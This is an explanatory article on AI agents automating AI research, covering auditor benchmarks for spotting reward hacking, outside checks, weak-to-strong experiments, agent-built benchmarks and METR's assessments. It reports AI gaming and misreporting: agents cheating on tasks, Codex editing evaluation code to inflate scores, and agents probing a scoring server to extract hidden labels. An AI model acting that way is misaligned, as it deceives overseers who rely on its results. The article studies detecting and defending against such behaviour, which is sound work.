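
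Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds for research, the rates from early 2026 are too high for current agents. But every rate in the table could also be an undercount, because it includes only what an auditor noticed.

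### Language models as auditors

HackBench measures how much of the hacking an auditor detects in 169 transcripts from 13 machine-learning research tasks. The median transcript is more than a million characters long and has 264 commands, one of which is part of a hack. The auditor is a language model that reads the whole transcript and lists the commands it classifies as part of a hack.

Precision is the share of the listed commands that really are offending. Recall is the share of the offending commands that the model lists. A model could get perfect recall by listing everything, so the main score, F1, combines the two:

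F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a transcript has one offending command, and the model lists it along with two others. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5. If the model lists only other commands and misses the offending one, F1 is 0.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
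| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Opus 5's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall because Li and colleagues calculate F1 for each transcript before averaging. A transcript with high recall and low precision, or the reverse, gets a low F1.

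Most of the hacks are artificial because agents had committed too few, of too few kinds, to fill a benchmark. GLM-5.2 created 128 of the transcripts by inserting offending commands into records of real runs and adjusting the later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people settled disagreements between them. Inserting hacks gives exact labels, but the inserted hacks may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The other 41 transcripts contain hacks that agents actually committed. GPT-5.6 Sol screened these first, so the set leaves out any hacks it missed, which may inflate GPT-5.6 Sol's recall.

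The task is stricter than ordinary auditing, where pointing to a nearby command is often enough for a reviewer to find the problem. It is also easier in one respect, because every transcript contains a hack, so the scores don't measure how often a model would accuse an honest agent. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report from November, describes a study in which model auditors caught about 98 per cent of the reward hacking in agent logs but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

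The ratio gets much worse when hacking is rare. With four hacks in 4,352 transcripts, as in the Occamy audit, an auditor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest transcripts would raise about 43 false alarms and catch at most four hacks.

### Checks from outside the agent

Some checks don't depend on the agent's honesty or on a model's reading of its transcript. Each covers different failures.

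| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private test data | Training on the test, fitting to its known make-up | Substituted models, skipped work |
| A grader the agent cannot edit | Altered grading, invented result files | Leaked data, flaws in the grader itself |
| A fresh run by someone else | Lucky seeds, invented results, omitted failures | Any fault that recurs in every run |
| A person reading the code and log | Substituted tasks, skipped work, brittle gains | A single bad command in a long transcript |

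Test data have to be kept where agents can't reach them, even if the rules already forbid their use. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that the most common loophole in its command-line tasks is that solutions are available on the internet. Agents in training for *Occamy-1.0* also found reference answers in public repositories, so the team isolated the agents' workspaces and restricted their tools. It applied the same protections when choosing examples for later training. If a developer picks the highest-scoring runs as examples, it may include runs in which the agent cheated, and training then teaches the model to cheat in the same way.

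A frozen grader prevents the crudest ways of inflating a score. In early trials of PostTrainBench, Codex changed the evaluation code to raise its scores. Rank and colleagues responded by rewriting the prompt and adding the judge, but both can fail. An agent cannot, however, alter a grader that runs on a machine it cannot access. Li and colleagues point out that even then, an agent that knows how the grader works can tailor its solution to the metric.

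Efroni considers that human inspection and model judges may both be unreliable, so the benchmark's tasks contain planted exploits, and a program detects whether an agent has used one. The resulting count is dependable for the planted exploits, but an agent may also find others.

Parameter Golf and the NanoGPT speedrun showed that reruns don't expose leaks or brittle gains, so someone still has to read the code and the log. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 12 hours to get through the median HackBench transcript. Terminal-Bench limits the work by having a model judge examine only the successful attempts in each submission, since a failed attempt has no score to inflate. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and the organisers plan to publish the judge so that entrants can check their own runs before submitting.

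## April to December 2026: can agents choose the question and build the test?

Private test data and locked graders protect a test that already exists. In nearly all the experiments so far, people chose the question and built the test, and the agents could easily check their progress. Researchers at Anthropic, Meta and METR have since studied harder cases: a scored problem with no good known solution, a benchmark that the agent itself must design, and work that only an expert can judge. Agents did very well on the scored problem and much less well on the other two. Researchers disagree about whether that gap is closing.

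### Training a strong model from a weak model's labels

In April, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup, a small model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and a larger model learns from the labels. The small model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, the small model had 0.5 billion parameters and the larger one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

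The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student after training on correct labels. If the teacher got 60 per cent right and the ceiling was 80 per cent, a student that got 70 per cent right would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed their own methods, tested them in separate workspaces and shared their findings on a forum. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

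The comparison favors the agents. The people spent 14 person-days tuning known methods, while the agents could invent methods and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set.

People also influenced where the agents looked by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. A second team of nine agents without these directions soon converged on a few ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this team almost tripled the human score, which puts its score just under 0.69.

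Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas will work. That is plausible when every experiment returns a score, but running more of them doesn't help an agent decide which of two questions is worth answering.

### Whether the methods held elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to other data, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The code score was about twice the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

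In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one method gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the most effective one, but according to the technical account, its PGR was 0.78. The trial therefore shows little about the method that reached 0.97.

The method in the trial estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own prediction. These can disagree. For example, the strong model might give reply A a 60 per cent chance of being better when the teacher labels B as better.

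| Teacher's accuracy on such examples | Weight for A | Weight for B | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 | B |
| 55% | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 | A |

In the second row, the method overrules an unreliable teacher. In the production trial, the strong model's judgements were too weak for this. If the model gives each reply a 50 per cent chance, the method always follows a teacher that is right more often than not, and so corrects none of its errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the model's judgements was too crude, so a better version might still work.

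The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On the code data, the agents tested whether the programs worked by running them, which made the teacher and student unnecessary. They also extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the hacked entries it detected. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in such research is moving from generating ideas to designing evaluations. Their experience supports this, since they had put substantial effort into making the data hard to exploit.

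### Ideas from 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August follow-up, tested more directly whether agents need people to choose a direction. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and on all ten problems the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

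For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, after up to eight hours of work on each. The agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours on average. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas and supplied only about four per problem, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem and saw the scores. The result is therefore stronger evidence that fast feedback helps than that agents have better ideas than people.

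The second comparison is more relevant to choosing directions. Some agents started from a researcher's idea and others chose their own starting point, and the human ideas did not improve the results. This suggests that agents can pick a reasonable starting point from published methods. It does not show that they could manage without human research, because both groups first read the same survey of those methods.

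People still decided what counted as success. They chose three to five benchmarks per problem, validated them, and combined the scores with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score if it neglected one benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for future work, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

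### A benchmark that an agent designed

The Meta paper that introduced HackBench also tested whether agents can take over the first of those jobs. Li and colleagues asked an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for research agents, a set-up they call AutoBenchmark. The agent chooses an ability to measure, gathers sources, and writes ten tasks with grading rules and reference solutions. Other models attempt the tasks, which the agent revises over ten rounds.

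The aim is a hard benchmark, because one that models already pass cannot show further progress. But impossible tasks and broken graders also produce low scores, so the agent's own reference solution had to score at least 0.9 out of 1 before any other model tried the tasks. A model judge then assessed whether the benchmark measured what it was supposed to and was correct, feasible and useful, and gave an overall verdict. Each new round started from the hardest version that had passed.

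The judge found faults that a score alone would not reveal. In one version, notes that were supposed to be neutral evidence gave away the answers. Another used textbook programming bugs that the models had probably memorised. In a third, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved only a university's home page.

Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave the agents. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, and Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. Claude Opus 5, which did not help design the benchmarks, attempted the best version of each.

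| Benchmark | Human direction | Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed instructions and selected sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed instructions and selected sources | 84.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a single sentence of direction helps only marginally, while detailed direction halves the score. Muse Spark's scores fit this conclusion. They were 90 on the unaided benchmark, and on Rebuttal Bench they were 84.4 with one sentence of direction and 43.5 with detailed direction. Opus 5's scores fit less clearly. They were 14.9 points lower with one sentence and another 17.2 lower with detailed direction, and on Graveyard Bench detailed direction made a difference of only 6.3 points.

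A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, tests whether models can repair bugs that make training worse without causing an error message. After five rounds, Li and colleagues split the run into two copies. The agent continued alone in one, while a person reviewed the results and told it how to build the tasks in the other. The copy with human advice ended with a harder benchmark. Because both copies had the same history and sources, this is a cleaner test of human advice than the comparison between different benchmarks.

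The unaided result comes from a single run, and each model attempted each of the ten tasks only once per round. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over ten tasks would have a standard error of about 9.5. The 17.2-point difference on Rebuttal Bench would then be only 1.3 times its standard error.

Muse Spark also designed the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmark's quality, so it may have missed the same faults in each role. It was a weak experimenter in Prime Intellect's August comparison, finishing far behind Opus 5. A stronger model might design a much better benchmark unaided, and Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

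### An agent that rewrites research agents

The self-improvement experiment by Srikanth and colleagues gave an agent more choice of direction than most scored tasks do. An outer agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, read the code and grades of earlier research agents and decided what to rewrite. Each new version then worked on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget. It could see public scores while working but was graded on private data. The experimenters kept a version only if it had the best grade so far.

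Nobody told the outer agent which part of the code to improve. Its accepted changes included a new way of choosing which solution to work on next and a memory that compressed earlier results. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. Two more runs also produced improvements, with two and four accepted changes.

The improved agents also did well on a weather-forecasting problem unlike the tasks used for grading. Two of the improved versions found the same kind of change to the forecasting program in every trial, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable one in at most one trial. This is good evidence that an agent can choose useful directions for improving a research method.

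This is weaker evidence about choosing research questions, because people chose the tasks, the budgets and the grading. Srikanth and colleagues also let an improved agent take over the rewriting. The new agent produced more accepted changes, but they could not show that it was better at rewriting than the human-built agent because of noise and cost.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR has tested agents on work with and without automatic scores. For work with checkable answers, it estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original results showed this horizon doubling every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results with tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom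 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The growth rate is more certain than the length of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

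METR had to rely on human judgment for other tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, much as Meta's agent did, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The same summary reports progress on evaluation design. METR rated the work of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is competent work and METR's staff wanted something better. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

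METR's tests of individual models had similar results. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that none of the public models tested by METR had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In a keep-or-discard loop, a person has already made these choices for the agent.

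In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

### Faster research at Anthropic

Benchmarks may miss what agents contribute inside an AI company. In October, METR used confidential information from Anthropic to examine how much AI was accelerating research there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports the main finding that capabilities progressed about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the preceding year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to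 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double overall progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, progress in methods is proportional to

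√(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling this takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra estimates about ten, because easy improvements run out faster when research speeds up, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a speedup of about 12.

That estimate matters for choosing questions. If researchers spent a fifth of their time choosing directions before AI, and AI did not speed that up, their work could speed up at most fivefold overall, even if everything else took no time. A tenfold speedup would require that AI help with choosing directions too, or that this took no more than a tenth of their time originally. Cotra's figure may be too high, though. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that part of the recent acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through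 reinforcement learning.

The acceleration could also have happened with people choosing all the main directions and using agents to test many more ideas and drop the bad ones sooner. METR's published measure of progress at Anthropic is an index built from benchmarks, so it cannot show who had the ideas.

### Is the gap closing?

One reading of these results is that the gap between scored and open-ended work is closing as models improve. The strongest direct evidence is METR's rating of evaluation design, which rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. The August experiment, in which human starting ideas made no difference, also supports it, as does the acceleration at Anthropic if Cotra's estimate is about right.

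The other reading is that the gap will last. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. AutoBenchmark's unaided run, METR's rejected evaluations and the lack of new methods in the August speedrun all fit this reading.

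Companies' data on their own work also support the second reading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated benchmark horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark estimates from a general capability index, not from METR's tests of the same models, so the exact ratios are doubtful. A smaller difference would still matter to a company deciding what work to give its agents.

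There is also a reason to expect the gap to last. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help by training models to judge work that people find hard to score. The production trial failed, so that hope is still untested at the scale where it would matter most.

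The two readings partly describe different things. Agents can improve at open-ended work while the gap between their open-ended and scored work widens. If the horizon for scored tasks doubles every four months and a comparable horizon for open-ended tasks doubles every eight, then after a year the first has grown eightfold and the second about threefold, so the ratio between them has roughly tripled. METR's two ratings a year apart show improvement, but they aren't in units that would allow this comparison.

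Repeated tests of the same open-ended task would help settle the question. Li and colleagues suggest using AutoBenchmark to track how well successive models create benchmarks, alone or with people. Tracking this would require several runs per model and human experts to judge the benchmarks, since a model that designs poor tests may also fail to recognise them.
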